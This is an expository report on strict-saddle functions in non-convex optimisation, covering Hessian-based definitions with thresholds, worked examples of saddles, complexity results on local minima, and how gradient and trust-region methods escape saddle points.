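# Strict-saddle functions in non-convex optimisation: the conditions, the examples, and when stochastic gradient descent escapes saddle points

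## Saddle points and the trouble they cause gradient methods

Non-convex optimisation is the search for low values of a function whose graph can have many valleys, peaks and mountain passes. Such functions arise whenever someone fits a complicated model to data. The function measures the model's error, and its variables are the model's adjustable numbers, sometimes millions of them. The standard methods compute the slope at the current point and take a step downhill. On a convex function, which has no separate valleys, this leads to the lowest value. On a non-convex function, these methods can stop or slow to a crawl at a saddle point, which is like the middle of a mountain pass, where the ground is level but drops away on either side. Strict-saddle functions are non-convex functions on which every saddle curves clearly downward in some direction. On these functions, simple methods provably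 get past the saddles and reach a minimum.

### What the derivatives decide

Let f be a function of d real variables with continuous second derivatives. Its gradient at a point x, written ∇f(x), is the vector of its d first partial derivatives. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length is the slope in that direction. The Hessian, ∇²f(x), is the symmetric d × d matrix of second partial derivatives. For a unit vector v, vᵀ∇²f(x)v is the second derivative of f at x in direction v, which is the curvature in that direction. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions, and the smallest, λ_min, is the lowest curvature in any direction.

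A stationary point, which many papers call a critical point, is a point where the gradient is zero. A point is a local minimum if the function has no lower value in some neighbourhood of it, and a global minimum if the function has no lower value anywhere. A local minimum that is not global is called spurious. *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (Ma, 2021) defines a saddle point as a stationary point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum.

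Close to a stationary point the first-order term of the Taylor expansion vanishes, which leaves

f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + ½ vᵀ∇²f(x)v.

The signs of the eigenvalues are enough to classify x in most cases. If all are positive, x is a local minimum. If all are negative, it is a local maximum, and if both signs occur, it is a saddle. A single negative eigenvalue rules out a local minimum.

When the Hessian at a stationary point has no negative eigenvalue and at least one zero eigenvalue, the second derivatives cannot determine whether the point is a local minimum. In one variable, x⁴ and x³ both have zero first and second derivatives at the origin, but only x⁴ has a minimum there. Ma's example in two variables is x₁² + x₂³. Its Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and 0, but the function decreases from the origin in the negative x₂ direction. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Local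 Minima and Related Notions*, call a stationary point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue a "second-order point". Every local minimum is a second-order point and every second-order point is stationary, but neither converse holds.

A strict saddle is a stationary point whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. This definition covers some local maxima, and *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) includes them deliberately. The convention is useful because a descent method faces the same situation at these maxima as at other strict saddles. A non-strict saddle is a saddle whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. At least one eigenvalue must then be zero, because if all were positive the point would be a local minimum.

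### Two saddles that look alike

*When Are Nonconvex Problems Not Scary?* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) compares the surfaces x² − y² and x³ − y³. Both have zero gradient at the origin, and from there both rise in some directions and fall in others.

The function x² − y² has gradient (2x, −2y) and a diagonal Hessian with entries 2 and −2. The eigenvector for −2 points along the y-axis, and a step of length t in that direction from the saddle point at the origin lowers the function by t². More generally, a step of length t from a saddle point along an eigenvector with negative eigenvalue λ lowers the quadratic approximation by ½|λ|t². The Hessian therefore gives a descent direction and an estimate of the decrease.

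For x³ − y³ the gradient is (3x², −3y²) and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 6x and −6y. The gradient and Hessian are both zero at the origin, so the function is constant there to second order. It decreases along positive y, but a step of length t lowers it by only t³. For t = 0.01 that is a millionth, compared with a ten-thousandth for x² − y². Sun and colleagues called a saddle "ridable" if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, and they used x³ − y³ to illustrate one that is not.

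A worse case is x²y + y², an example from Anandkumar and Ge's *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (2016). Along every straight line through the origin, this function at first rises or stays level, but along the parabola y = −x²/2 its value is −x⁴/4, which is negative everywhere except at the origin. Anandkumar and Ge developed an efficient algorithm that uses third derivatives to escape saddles of the x³ − y³ kind, and proved that the corresponding task one order higher is intractable in general.

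### Gradient descent, SGD and three kinds of regularity

Gradient descent repeats one rule:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η∇f(xₜ),

where the step size η is a small positive number. When f is an average over a large body of data, each exact gradient costs a full pass through that data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) avoids the cost by using a random vector gₜ whose average is the true gradient, typically the gradient of the error on one randomly drawn data point:

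xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηgₜ, with E[gₜ | xₜ] = ∇f(xₜ).

The difference gₜ − ∇f(xₜ) is the gradient noise, and σ stands for its size.

Proofs about these methods need limits on how fast f can curve. The function cos x, which has minima at the odd multiples of π and maxima at the even ones, illustrates all three of the usual conditions.

A function is ℓ-smooth if ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ ℓ‖x − y‖ for all x and y, or equivalently if every Hessian eigenvalue lies between −ℓ and ℓ. The second derivative of cos x is −cos x, which stays between −1 and 1, so cos x is 1-smooth. The function x⁴ is not ℓ-smooth on the whole line for any ℓ, because its second derivative 12x² grows without limit.

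A function f has a ρ-Lipschitz Hessian if ‖∇²f(x) − ∇²f(y)‖ ≤ ρ‖x − y‖ for all x and y, where the norm on the left is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference. This limits how quickly the curvature can change, so if f curves downward in some direction at one point, it still does so a short distance away. The third derivative of cos x is at most 1 in absolute value, so ρ = 1 works for cos x. For any quadratic, ρ = 0 works.

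A function is α-strongly convex, for some α > 0, if every Hessian eigenvalue is at least α at every point. The function cos x is not strongly convex overall, but within π/3 of its minimum at π its second derivative is at least ½, so it is ½-strongly convex there. The function x⁴ is convex but not strongly convex, because its second derivative is zero at its minimum.

Smoothness alone guarantees that gradient descent reaches a point with a small gradient. With η = 1/ℓ, each step lowers f by at least ‖∇f(xₜ)‖²/(2ℓ). If the lowest value of f is f*, the total decrease cannot exceed f(x₀) − f*, so within 2ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε² steps the method must pass through a point with gradient norm at most ε. If f is α-strongly convex, that point is within ε/α of the minimum.

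### Why a small gradient is not enough

Without convexity, the same guarantee is much less useful, because maxima and saddle points also have zero gradient. *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness* (2026) still starts from the gap between reaching a stationary point and reaching a minimum.

Gradient descent on x² − y² with step size η multiplies the first coordinate by 1 − 2η and the second by 1 + 2η at each step. With η = 0.1, these factors are 0.8 and 1.2. From a start at (1, 0.000001), the gradient norm falls from 2 to below 0.01 at step 24 and stays below 0.01 through step 46. A program that stops when the gradient norm falls below 0.01 would halt at step 24 and report success, although the function has no minimum. If the method keeps running, it moves away from the saddle, and the second coordinate passes 1 by step 76. On x³ − y³, with the same start and step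 size, the second coordinate needs about 3.3 million steps to get that far. On both functions, gradient descent converges to the saddle if the second coordinate starts at exactly zero.

The obvious remedy is to compute the Hessian whenever the gradient is small. This works on the first surface but fails on the second, and it takes a lot of computation, since a million variables mean a Hessian with a trillion entries. Even knowing all the derivatives does not make it easy in general to check whether a point is a local minimum. Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, proved that for quadratic functions under simple constraints, checking whether a given point fails to be a local minimum is NP-complete. A fast general method for this check would therefore give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

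The proof uses copositive matrices, which are matrices Q such that xᵀQx ≥ 0 for every x with no negative entries. The origin is a local minimum of xᵀQx over these x exactly when Q is copositive, and testing for copositivity is hard. Replacing each variable by its square removes the constraint and leaves a degree-four polynomial whose first, second and third derivatives all vanish at the origin.

Later papers, including one by Sun and colleagues, cite this theorem for the claim that *finding* a local minimum is NP-hard. Finding one is a different problem from checking one, since a point that is hard to check may have a neighbour that is easy to check. For example, when neither variable is negative, the function 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂² has a local minimum at (1, 0) but not at the origin. Pardalos and Vavasis listed the complexity of finding a local minimum as an open problem in 1992, and Ahmadi and Zhang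 settled it in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* (2020). They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a local minimum of a quadratic function over a bounded region with flat sides, or even a point within distance cⁿ of one, where n is the number of variables and c is any constant. They also proved that deciding whether an unconstrained polynomial of degree four has a local minimum is NP-hard, by turning a graph into a polynomial that has a local minimum exactly when the graph contains no set of r vertices without an edge between any two of them.

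For unconstrained functions, checking whether a stationary point is a local minimum can be hard only when the Hessian there has a zero eigenvalue and no negative one. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the point is not a local minimum, and if all the eigenvalues are positive, it is. Both tests are fast, so a condition that rules out the remaining case makes the check fast at every stationary point.

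### Where the strict-saddle idea came from

Interest in saddle points rose in 2014, when Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddle points, not poor local minima, are the main obstacle in high dimensions. For random Gaussian functions, the probability that all curvatures at a stationary point are positive falls exponentially with the number of variables, except at function values close to the global minimum. The stationary points they found in small neural networks trained on shrunken images fitted this pattern, with a larger share of negative Hessian eigenvalues at higher error.

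Later work has weakened this evidence. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that search methods of this type often settle at points where the gradient is not zero, and that these points produce much the same pattern. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write that the assumptions behind the analogy with random functions remain unverified for practical networks. Poor minima also exist in very simple networks. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for tiny steps, frequently ended in a spurious minimum when training a two-layer network on data from another network of the same width.

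Symmetry is a stronger reason to expect saddles. Jain and Kar (2017), in *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning*, take the function x⁴ − 4x² + 4, which has two equally good minima at ±√2 and a local maximum between them, and add up copies of it, one per variable. With ten variables, the sum has 1,024 minima, all of them global, and 58,025 other stationary points. Each of these other points has at least one variable at zero, where the curvature is −8, so all of them are strict saddles. Similarly, when a problem's solution is a list whose order is arbitrary, each ordering is a separate minimum, and saddles lie between them.

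Two groups arrived at the strict-saddle idea in 2015. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) studied tensor decomposition, which splits a many-way array of numbers into simple components. It named the property in this setting and proved that SGD with a little extra noise gets close to a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) studied dictionary learning, the search for a set of basic signals from which each observed signal needs only a few. It showed that the objective has, with high probability, no spurious minima, and used a method based on second derivatives to get past the saddles. Later that year Sun, Qu and Wright grouped both problems with several others into one class, noting that the term "strict saddle" was already in use in the optimisation literature. Both groups attached numerical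 thresholds to the property, because a gradient method does hardly better at a saddle whose only negative eigenvalue is −10⁻¹² than on x³ − y³.

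## The three conditions that define a strict-saddle function

### A definition without constants

In the simplest definition, from Ge and colleagues, a twice differentiable function is strict saddle if its Hessian has only positive eigenvalues at every local minimum and at least one negative eigenvalue at every other stationary point. This excludes functions with stationary points that the Hessian cannot classify.

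Some papers use a weaker definition. In *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness*, every stationary point must be a local minimum or a strict saddle, but the Hessian at a minimum may have zero eigenvalues. The function x⁴ satisfies only this weaker definition.

Neither form limits how long a method takes. The negative eigenvalue at a saddle may be tiny, and both forms restrict only the points where the gradient is exactly zero, where an algorithm almost never lands. For example, the function x³ + 10⁻⁶x has slope 3x² + 10⁻⁶, which is never zero, so it has no stationary point and meets both forms trivially. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 still needs about 18,000 steps to get from x = 1 to x = −1, and it spends more than 17,000 of them within 0.01 of the origin.

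On a closed, bounded region, the stronger form implies some constants. Every local minimum is isolated, because its Hessian has only positive eigenvalues, so the region contains finitely many. If we remove a small open ball around each, every remaining point has a non-zero gradient or a negative smallest eigenvalue, so the larger of ‖∇f(x)‖ and −λ_min(∇²f(x)) is positive. This larger value is continuous, so it has a positive minimum m on the remaining set, which is closed and bounded. Every remaining point therefore has a gradient of norm at least m or an eigenvalue of at most −m. But m could be 10⁻¹², or could shrink exponentially as the dimension grows, so a bound on the running time needs the constants in the definition itself.

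### The definition with thresholds

Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Fast Rates for Empirical Risk Minimization of Strict Saddle Problems*, use three constants. A twice continuously differentiable function f is (α, γ, τ)-strict saddle if it has no spurious local minimum and every point x meets at least one of these conditions:

1. Large gradient: ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ τ.
2. Negative curvature: λ_min(∇²f(x)) ≤ −γ.
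3. Closeness to a good minimum: for some ν > 0 there is a local minimum x* with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ν, and f is α-strongly convex within distance 2ν of x*.

Where the gradient condition holds, an ordinary gradient step lowers the function by a known amount.

The curvature condition can hold at non-stationary points as well as stationary ones. This matters because the gradient near a saddle is small but nonzero. If the Hessian is ρ-Lipschitz and has an eigenvalue of −2γ at a saddle, then at every point within γ/ρ of the saddle it has an eigenvalue of −γ or lower, so all of those points satisfy the condition.

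The closeness condition requires every point with a small gradient and no clear downward curvature to lie near a minimum, in a region where the function is strongly convex. Strong convexity also puts these points within τ/α of that minimum.

The conditions can overlap. Goyens and Royer (2024), in *Riemannian trust-region methods for strict saddle functions with complexity guarantees*, point out that a point with a large gradient may also have negative curvature or lie near a minimum. But a point in the bowl of a minimum cannot have negative curvature, since all curvatures there are at least α.

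The radius ν in the third condition can differ from point to point and be as small as one likes. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz could leave it unrestricted because they were asking a statistical question, namely how much data it takes before the minimiser of the average loss on a sample also does well on new data. They drop one of the n data points and ask where the minimiser moves. Suppose no single loss has a slope above L or a curvature above ℓ in absolute value. Then at the new minimiser the original average has a gradient of at most L/n and no eigenvalue below −ℓ/n. Once n exceeds both L/τ and ℓ/γ, the new minimiser satisfies neither the gradient condition nor the curvature condition, so it must be in the strongly convex region around a minimum. The standard argument for strongly convex functions then bounds the effect of the dropped point by 2L²/(αn), whatever the size of that region.

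### The same letters with different meanings

Papers on strict-saddle functions use the letter γ for different quantities. It stands for the negative curvature in Ge and colleagues' definition, the strong convexity in Sun and colleagues' definition, and the radius around a minimum in Ma's. The table translates six definitions, including one from *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017).

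| Definition | Gradient threshold (τ) | Negative curvature (γ) | Strong convexity (α) | Radius (δ) | Must all local minima be global? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz | τ | γ | α | ν, of any size | Yes |
| Ge and colleagues | ε | γ | α | δ | No |
| Sun and colleagues | β | α | γ | δ | Yes for "X functions", no for "ridable" ones |
| Ma | α | β | none | γ | No, but his theorem on global minima assumes it |
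| Jin and colleagues | θ | γ | in a separate assumption | ζ | No |
| Goyens and Royer | α | β | γ | δ | No |

Below, α, γ, τ and δ have the meanings in the column headings. The definitions by Sun and colleagues and by Goyens and Royer are the most easily confused. Both use (α, β, γ, δ), but with the meanings of α and β swapped, so the two papers list the same four constants for one eigenvector problem in different orders.

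The more important differences are in the last column and in the strong convexity column.

Sun and colleagues call a function ridable if every point meets one of the three conditions, and an X function if, in addition, every local minimum is global. The definition used by Ge and colleagues does not require local minima to be global, but they prove separately, for their tensor problem, that every local minimum is a correct answer. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz include this requirement in their definition, but remark that for a target accuracy ε it is enough if every local minimum is within ε/2 of the lowest value.

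In this report, a strict-saddle function is one that meets the three conditions, whether or not its minima are global. A function has a benign landscape if every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a strict saddle. Neither property implies the other.

Ma requires only that a point with a small gradient and no strong negative curvature be within a given radius of some local minimum. The function need not be strongly convex there, so x⁴ qualifies. Some functions with non-strict saddles also qualify, if the saddles are close enough to a minimum. For example, x⁴/4 + x³/30 has slope x²(x + 0.1). Its only local minimum, at x = −0.1, is global, but it also has a stationary point at 0, where the second derivative is zero. The definition holds with a radius of 0.2 around the minimum, since the slope outside that radius is at least 0.002 in absolute value. Yet gradient descent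 with a small step size, started at x = 0.1, converges to 0 instead of the minimum. The definition of Ge and colleagues excludes this function for any choice of constants.

Ma's theorem on global minima therefore uses a stronger assumption, in which the radius shrinks with the gradient. There must be a constant c > 0 such that, for every small enough ε, any point whose gradient has norm at most ε and whose Hessian has no eigenvalue below a fixed negative level is within εᶜ of a global minimum. The example above fails this condition at 0, where the gradient is zero but the minimum is 0.1 away. The function x⁴ satisfies it with c = 1/3, because a slope of size at most ε means |x| ≤ (ε/4)^(1/3). Ma warns that the phrase "all local minima are global" can mislead on its own, since some functions with that property are still hard to optimise.

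Jin and colleagues measure the distance to the set of all local minima and make strong convexity a separate assumption, for which they also offer a weaker substitute. Their definition therefore covers problems whose minima form a continuous curve or surface, where strong convexity is impossible because the function is flat along the set of minima. Agyei-Kodie, Huang and colleagues (2026) study such a problem in *Strict-Saddle Landscapes and Multi-Rank Geometry in Low-Tubal-Rank Tensor Sensing*, recovering a structured three-way array from linear measurements. Their radius is proportional to the gradient threshold in the well-behaved cases, but in general they can guarantee only a radius proportional to its cube root, as for x⁴.

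### Why the bowl is twice as wide as the radius

In most of these definitions, the point must lie within δ of a minimum, and the function must be strongly convex within 2δ of that minimum. The strongly convex region is larger because a method that starts within δ of the minimum may step slightly outside that distance. Without strong convexity there, nothing guarantees that the next step leads back.

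Goyens and Royer use the margin explicitly. They study a method that takes Newton steps near a minimum, which means that it jumps to the lowest point of the local quadratic approximation. In ordinary flat space, their argument goes like this:

- The current point is within δ of the minimum, and its gradient norm is below αδ/2.
- Inside the bowl a Newton step is no longer than the gradient norm divided by α, so the method moves by less than δ/2.
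- The new point is therefore within 1.5δ of the minimum. This may be outside δ, but it is inside 2δ, where the function is still strongly convex.
- Strong convexity bounds the new distance by 2/α times the new gradient norm. That norm is smaller than the old one, given a further limit on the size of the starting gradient, so the new distance is below δ.

The method is then in the same position as at the start of the argument, so the same reasoning applies to the next step. Ge and colleagues need strong convexity near the minimum for SGD because random noise pushes the iterate around and strong convexity pulls it back towards the minimum.

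The wider bowl also keeps minima apart. A strongly convex function has at most one stationary point, so no other local minimum can lie within 2δ of x*. The textbook of Jain and Kar explicitly requires the function to be α-strongly convex within 2δ of every local minimum, but this already follows from the definition of Ge and colleagues. A local minimum has zero gradient and no negative curvature, so under that definition it must lie in the bowl of some minimum. The only stationary point in that bowl is the minimum at its centre, so the two minima are the same point.

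For an ℓ-smooth function, the version of Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz also gives a fixed radius. Smoothness keeps the gradient norm below τ at every point closer than τ/ℓ to a local minimum x*, so each of these points must meet the curvature condition or the closeness condition. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is then either at most −γ or at least α. This eigenvalue changes continuously and is at least α at x*, so it stays at least α at all these points. The function is therefore α-strongly convex out to 2δ with δ = τ/(2ℓ). If the gradient threshold drops to ατ/(2ℓ), every point that fails the gradient and curvature conditions also lies within δ of a local minimum. The three-constant version thus implies the four-constant one, with a smaller gradient threshold.

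### A worked example

Consider f(x, y) = x²/2 + (y² − 1)²/4. Its gradient is (x, y³ − y), and its Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 3y² − 1. The gradient is zero at three points. At (0, 1) and (0, −1) the Hessian entries are 1 and 2, so both points are local minima. They are also global minima, because f is zero there and never negative. At the origin the entries are 1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle. The function therefore satisfies the definition without constants, and the next step is to find the constants.

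For γ = 0.5, the curvature condition holds where 3y² − 1 ≤ −0.5, which means y² ≤ 1/6, or |y| ≤ 0.408. These points form a horizontal strip around the saddle, and x can have any value in it.

With δ = 0.15, every point within 2δ = 0.3 of (0, 1) has y ≥ 0.7, so 3y² − 1 is at least 3 × 0.49 − 1 = 0.47. The other Hessian entry is always 1, so f is 0.47-strongly convex in this ball, and α = 0.47. By symmetry, the same holds around (0, −1).

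All other points must have a large gradient. The case y < 0 is the mirror image of y > 0, so we only need to check points with y > 0.408 that lie more than 0.15 away from (0, 1). The second component of the gradient has size y|y² − 1|.

- For y between 0.408 and 0.85, this size first rises and then falls, so it is smallest at one of the ends. It is 0.34 at y = 0.408 and 0.236 at y = 0.85.
- For y above 1.15, it grows with y, starting from 0.37.
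- For y between 0.85 and 1.15, write it as y(y + 1)|y − 1|. Since y(y + 1) is at least 1.57 here, the size is at least |y − 1|. The squared gradient norm is then at least x² + (y − 1)², which is the squared distance from (0, 1), and that distance is more than 0.15.

So the gradient norm is at least 0.15 everywhere outside the strip and the two balls, and τ = 0.15 works. No larger τ works with this δ, because the gradient norm is barely above 0.15 just outside the ball, near (0.15, 1). The function thus meets Ge and colleagues' definition with α = 0.47, γ = 0.5, τ = 0.15 and δ = 0.15.

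These constants are not unique, and improving one often worsens another. With δ = 0.05, α rises to 1 but τ falls to 0.05. With δ = 0.2, τ rises to 0.2 but α falls to 0.08, because the larger ball reaches almost to y = 0.577, where the curvature changes sign. With δ = 0.15, one could raise γ to 0.92 without changing the other constants. At γ = 1, the strip shrinks to the line y = 0, and points just above the saddle, where the gradient is almost zero, meet none of the conditions.

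The constants α, γ and τ are also meaningful only relative to ℓ and ρ. Multiplying f by 1,000 multiplies all three by 1,000 without changing the shape of the landscape. As with x⁴, ℓ and ρ exist here only on a bounded region. For |y| ≤ 1.5, one can take ℓ = 5.75 and ρ = 9.

A strict-saddle function can have local minima that are not global. For example, adding 0.1y to f moves the minima to about (0, 0.95) and (0, −1.05), where the values are about 0.10 and −0.10, so the first minimum is spurious. The saddle shifts slightly and has a curvature of about −0.97, so the three conditions still hold with slightly different constants.

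### Constraints and curved surfaces

In many applications the variable has to satisfy equations. In the eigenvector problem, for example, x must have length 1, so the search takes place on a sphere. We can't test for a minimum on the sphere by checking whether the ordinary gradient is zero, because the gradient there may be large, as long as it is perpendicular to the surface.

Ge and colleagues handle constraints c₁(x) = 0, …, c_m(x) = 0 with the Lagrangian, which is f minus a weighted sum of the constraint functions:

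L(x, λ) = f(x) − λ₁c₁(x) − … − λ_m c_m(x).

At each x they choose the weights λᵢ that make the gradient of L in x as short as possible. What is left of the gradient,

χ(x) = ∇f(x) − Σ λᵢ∇cᵢ(x),

is the part of ∇f that lies in the tangent space, the set of directions that run along the surface at x. The matching second-derivative matrix is

M(x) = ∇²f(x) − Σ λᵢ∇²cᵢ(x),

and only its values vᵀM(x)v for tangent directions v matter. The three conditions then carry over. Either ‖χ(x)‖ ≥ τ, or some unit tangent vector v has vᵀM(x)v ≤ −γ, or there is a local minimum within δ around which vᵀM(x′)v ≥ α for every unit tangent vector v at every allowed point x′ within 2δ.

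On the unit sphere the formulas are short. The constraint is ‖x‖² − 1 = 0, the best weight is xᵀ∇f(x)/2, and

χ(x) = ∇f(x) − (xᵀ∇f(x))x and M(x) = ∇²f(x) − (xᵀ∇f(x))I,

where I is the identity matrix. The term with I carries the effect of the sphere's own curvature, and it can create negative curvature where f has none. Take f(x, y) = y² on the unit circle. On the plane this function is convex. At the point (0, 1) its gradient is (0, 2), which points straight out of the circle, so χ = 0. The Hessian has entries 0 and 2, and subtracting 2I leaves −2 and 0. The tangent direction at this point is (1, 0), so the curvature along the circle is −2. The angle θ confirms this: on the circle f equals sin²θ, which has a maximum at the top. In the terminology here (0, 1) is a strict saddle, although the Hessian of f has no negative eigenvalue anywhere.

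Every problem on a sphere has such points. A continuous function on a sphere always has a global maximum, and unless the function is constant, that maximum is not a local minimum lying in a bowl. The gradient there is zero, so only the curvature condition can hold.

Sun and colleagues instead define f on a Riemannian manifold, a smooth curved space with a notion of length, and state the conditions using the manifold's own gradient and Hessian. They note that their conditions coincide with those of Ge and colleagues in flat space, and that the two papers' derivatives are identical for the tensor problems on spheres. The manifold version also covers some useful spaces that are not the solution set of a list of equations, such as the symmetric positive definite matrices of a given size. Goyens and Royer use the same approach and measure distance and strong convexity along geodesics, the manifold's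 counterpart of straight lines.

The Lagrangian version also requires the gradients of the constraints to be linearly independent, and Ge and colleagues put a lower bound on how close to dependent they may come. Together with smooth constraints, this bound limits how sharply the constraint surface can bend, so after a short step along the tangent space, projecting back to the surface moves the point only slightly.

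Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz change the third condition for constrained problems. In place of strong convexity in a ball, they require a local minimum x* with

‖∇L(x)‖²/(2α) ≥ L(x) − L(x*) ≥ (α/2)‖x − x*‖²,

where L(x) is the Lagrangian with the best weights and ∇L(x) is the tangent gradient χ(x). In words, the gradient is large whenever the value is well above the minimum, and the value is well above the minimum whenever x is far from it. Without constraints, α-strong convexity implies both inequalities. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the inequalities are often easier to prove directly, and they suspect that the constrained proof of Ge and colleagues needs them too.

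### Generic functions and Morse theory

Sun and colleagues remark that the strict-saddle property is less restrictive than it looks, because a generic smooth function has it. This follows from a result in Morse theory, the branch of topology that studies spaces through the stationary points of functions on them, that a generic smooth function is a Morse function. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) defines a Morse function as a twice differentiable function whose Hessian is invertible at every stationary point. An invertible matrix has no zero eigenvalue, so each stationary point of a Morse function is either a minimum with only positive curvatures or a point with a negative eigenvalue. This is the strict-saddle definition without its constants. A function can meet that definition without being Morse. For example, y⁴ − x² has a strict saddle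 at the origin, where its Hessian has eigenvalues −2 and 0.

Morse functions are typical in the sense that, for any smooth f, the function f(x) + aᵀx is Morse for almost every vector a, meaning all a outside a set of volume zero. Adding the linear term leaves the Hessian unchanged and only changes where the gradient vanishes. For almost every a, the Hessian is invertible at all of those points.

This result does not bound γ away from zero. The function x³ has a degenerate stationary point at 0. For any c > 0, the tilted function x³ − cx is Morse, with a minimum at √(c/3) and a maximum at −√(c/3), but the curvatures there are only ±2√(3c). Their magnitude is 0.0035 for c = 10⁻⁶ and 0.0000035 for c = 10⁻¹². Deliberately tilting an objective is therefore a poor remedy, because a slight tilt leaves tiny constants and a strong one changes the problem.

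Theorems that depend on the size of the eigenvalues assume a lower bound on it. Mei and colleagues call a function strongly Morse if the eigenvalues at its stationary points are all at least a fixed distance from zero. They apply this to the population risk, the average error over all possible data. With somewhat more data points than parameters, the error on the actual sample then has the same number of stationary points, of the same types. *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk* (2019) states a version that also covers nearly stationary points, in which every eigenvalue must be at least γ in absolute value wherever the gradient norm is at most τ. This comes close to the three conditions, because a point with a small gradient then has either an eigenvalue of −γ or lower, or only eigenvalues of γ or higher. In the second case, if the Hessian is ρ-Lipschitz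 and τ < γ²/(8ρ), a local minimum lies within 2τ/γ of the point.

The generic result also does not show whether a *particular* function is strict saddle, and the functions that people want to minimise are rarely typical. Many have symmetries. If every rotation of a solution is also a solution, the minima form a continuous family, the Hessian is zero in the directions along it, and the function is not Morse. This is why *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk* drops the Morse assumption. It applies its theory to matrix sensing, the recovery of a matrix from linear measurements, and to phase retrieval, the recovery of a signal from measurements without their signs or phases. The degree-four polynomials in Murty and Kabadi's hardness proof are not typical either. Almost any tilt would remove their degeneracy, but minimising the tilted polynomial would be a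 different problem.

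## From the three conditions to a global minimum

### Stopping close to a minimum

A numerical method rarely lands on a point where the gradient is exactly zero, so a useful guarantee has to cover points that are only nearly stationary. The usual definition goes back to a 2006 paper by Nesterov and Polyak on a version of Newton's method with a cubic penalty on long steps. For a function with a ρ-Lipschitz Hessian, an ε-second-order stationary point is a point x with

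‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and λ_min(∇²f(x)) ≥ −√(ρε).

The tolerance √(ρε) makes the two tests about equally strict. Suppose the Hessian at x has an eigenvalue −κ. A step of length t along its eigenvector, with the sign chosen so that f does not increase to first order, lowers f by at least κt²/2 − ρt³/6. The second term bounds the effect of the Hessian changing along the step. The guaranteed decrease is largest at t = 2κ/ρ, where it equals 2κ³/(3ρ²). For κ = √(ρε), this is ⅔√(ε³/ρ). If instead the gradient has norm ε and no curvature exceeds √(ρε), a step of length √(ε/ρ) along the negative gradient lowers f by at least ⅓√(ε³/ρ), which is the same order.

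Passing both tests does not guarantee that a minimum is near. On x³ − y³, for example, the origin passes for every ε. On a strict-saddle function, however, the tests are enough once ε < τ and ε < γ²/ρ:

- The gradient norm is at most ε, which is below τ, so the gradient condition fails.
- The smallest eigenvalue is at least −√(ρε), which is above −γ, so the curvature condition fails.
- Every point meets at least one of the three conditions, so x meets the closeness condition. It lies within δ of a local minimum x*, and f is α-strongly convex within 2δ of x*.

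Strong convexity then gives ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε/α and f(x) − f(x*) ≤ ε²/(2α). If every local minimum is also global, f(x) is within ε²/(2α) of the global minimum.

The worked example x²/2 + (y² − 1)²/4 has constants α = 0.47, γ = 0.5, τ = 0.15 and δ = 0.15, with ρ = 9 for |y| ≤ 1.5. The curvature condition sets the limit on ε, because γ²/ρ is 0.028, which is less than τ. With ε = 0.01, any point in this region that passes both tests is within 0.022 of a minimum, and the function value there is within 0.00011 of the lowest. With ε = 0.12, which is still below τ, the guarantee fails because the curvature tolerance is 1.04 and the saddle at the origin, whose negative eigenvalue is −1, passes both tests.

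### Why the minima must also be global

The three conditions lead only to a local minimum. When 0.1y was added to the worked example, all three still held, but the minimum near (0, 0.95) was no longer global.

Gradient descent with a small step size, started at (0, 1), converges to that minimum. The point passes both tests for every ε, but the function's value there is 0.20 above its global minimum. Gradient descent converges to the same point from every start with y above 0.101, the saddle's y-coordinate. Reducing ε only brings the method closer to this local minimum.

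In the lecture slides *Optimisation à points selles stricts*, Royer (2026) describes the outcome for strict-saddle functions as closeness to a global minimum, which is right only if all local minima are global. This has to be proved separately for each problem. Sun and colleagues note that their method also works without this property if any local minimum is acceptable.

### What a trust-region step does in each region

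Sun and colleagues reach the minimum with a trust-region method. At the current point x, with gradient g and Hessian H, the method builds the quadratic model

m(s) = f(x) + gᵀs + ½sᵀHs

and moves by the step s that minimises m among all steps of length at most Δ. The radius Δ marks how far the model can be trusted. On a curved surface such as a sphere, s lies in the tangent space, and a further operation, a retraction, brings the new point back to the surface.

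The model's minimiser s over a ball of radius Δ can be computed even when the model has negative curvature. It solves (H + λI)s = −g for some λ ≥ 0 that leaves H + λI with no negative eigenvalue. If g = 0 and H has a negative eigenvalue, s is a step of length Δ along an eigenvector for the lowest eigenvalue of H. The method therefore leaves a strict saddle even when it starts exactly on it, where gradient descent would not move. In the worked example, with Δ = 0.1, the step from the origin goes to (0, 0.1) or (0, −0.1). The predicted decrease is 0.005 and the actual decrease is 0.004975.

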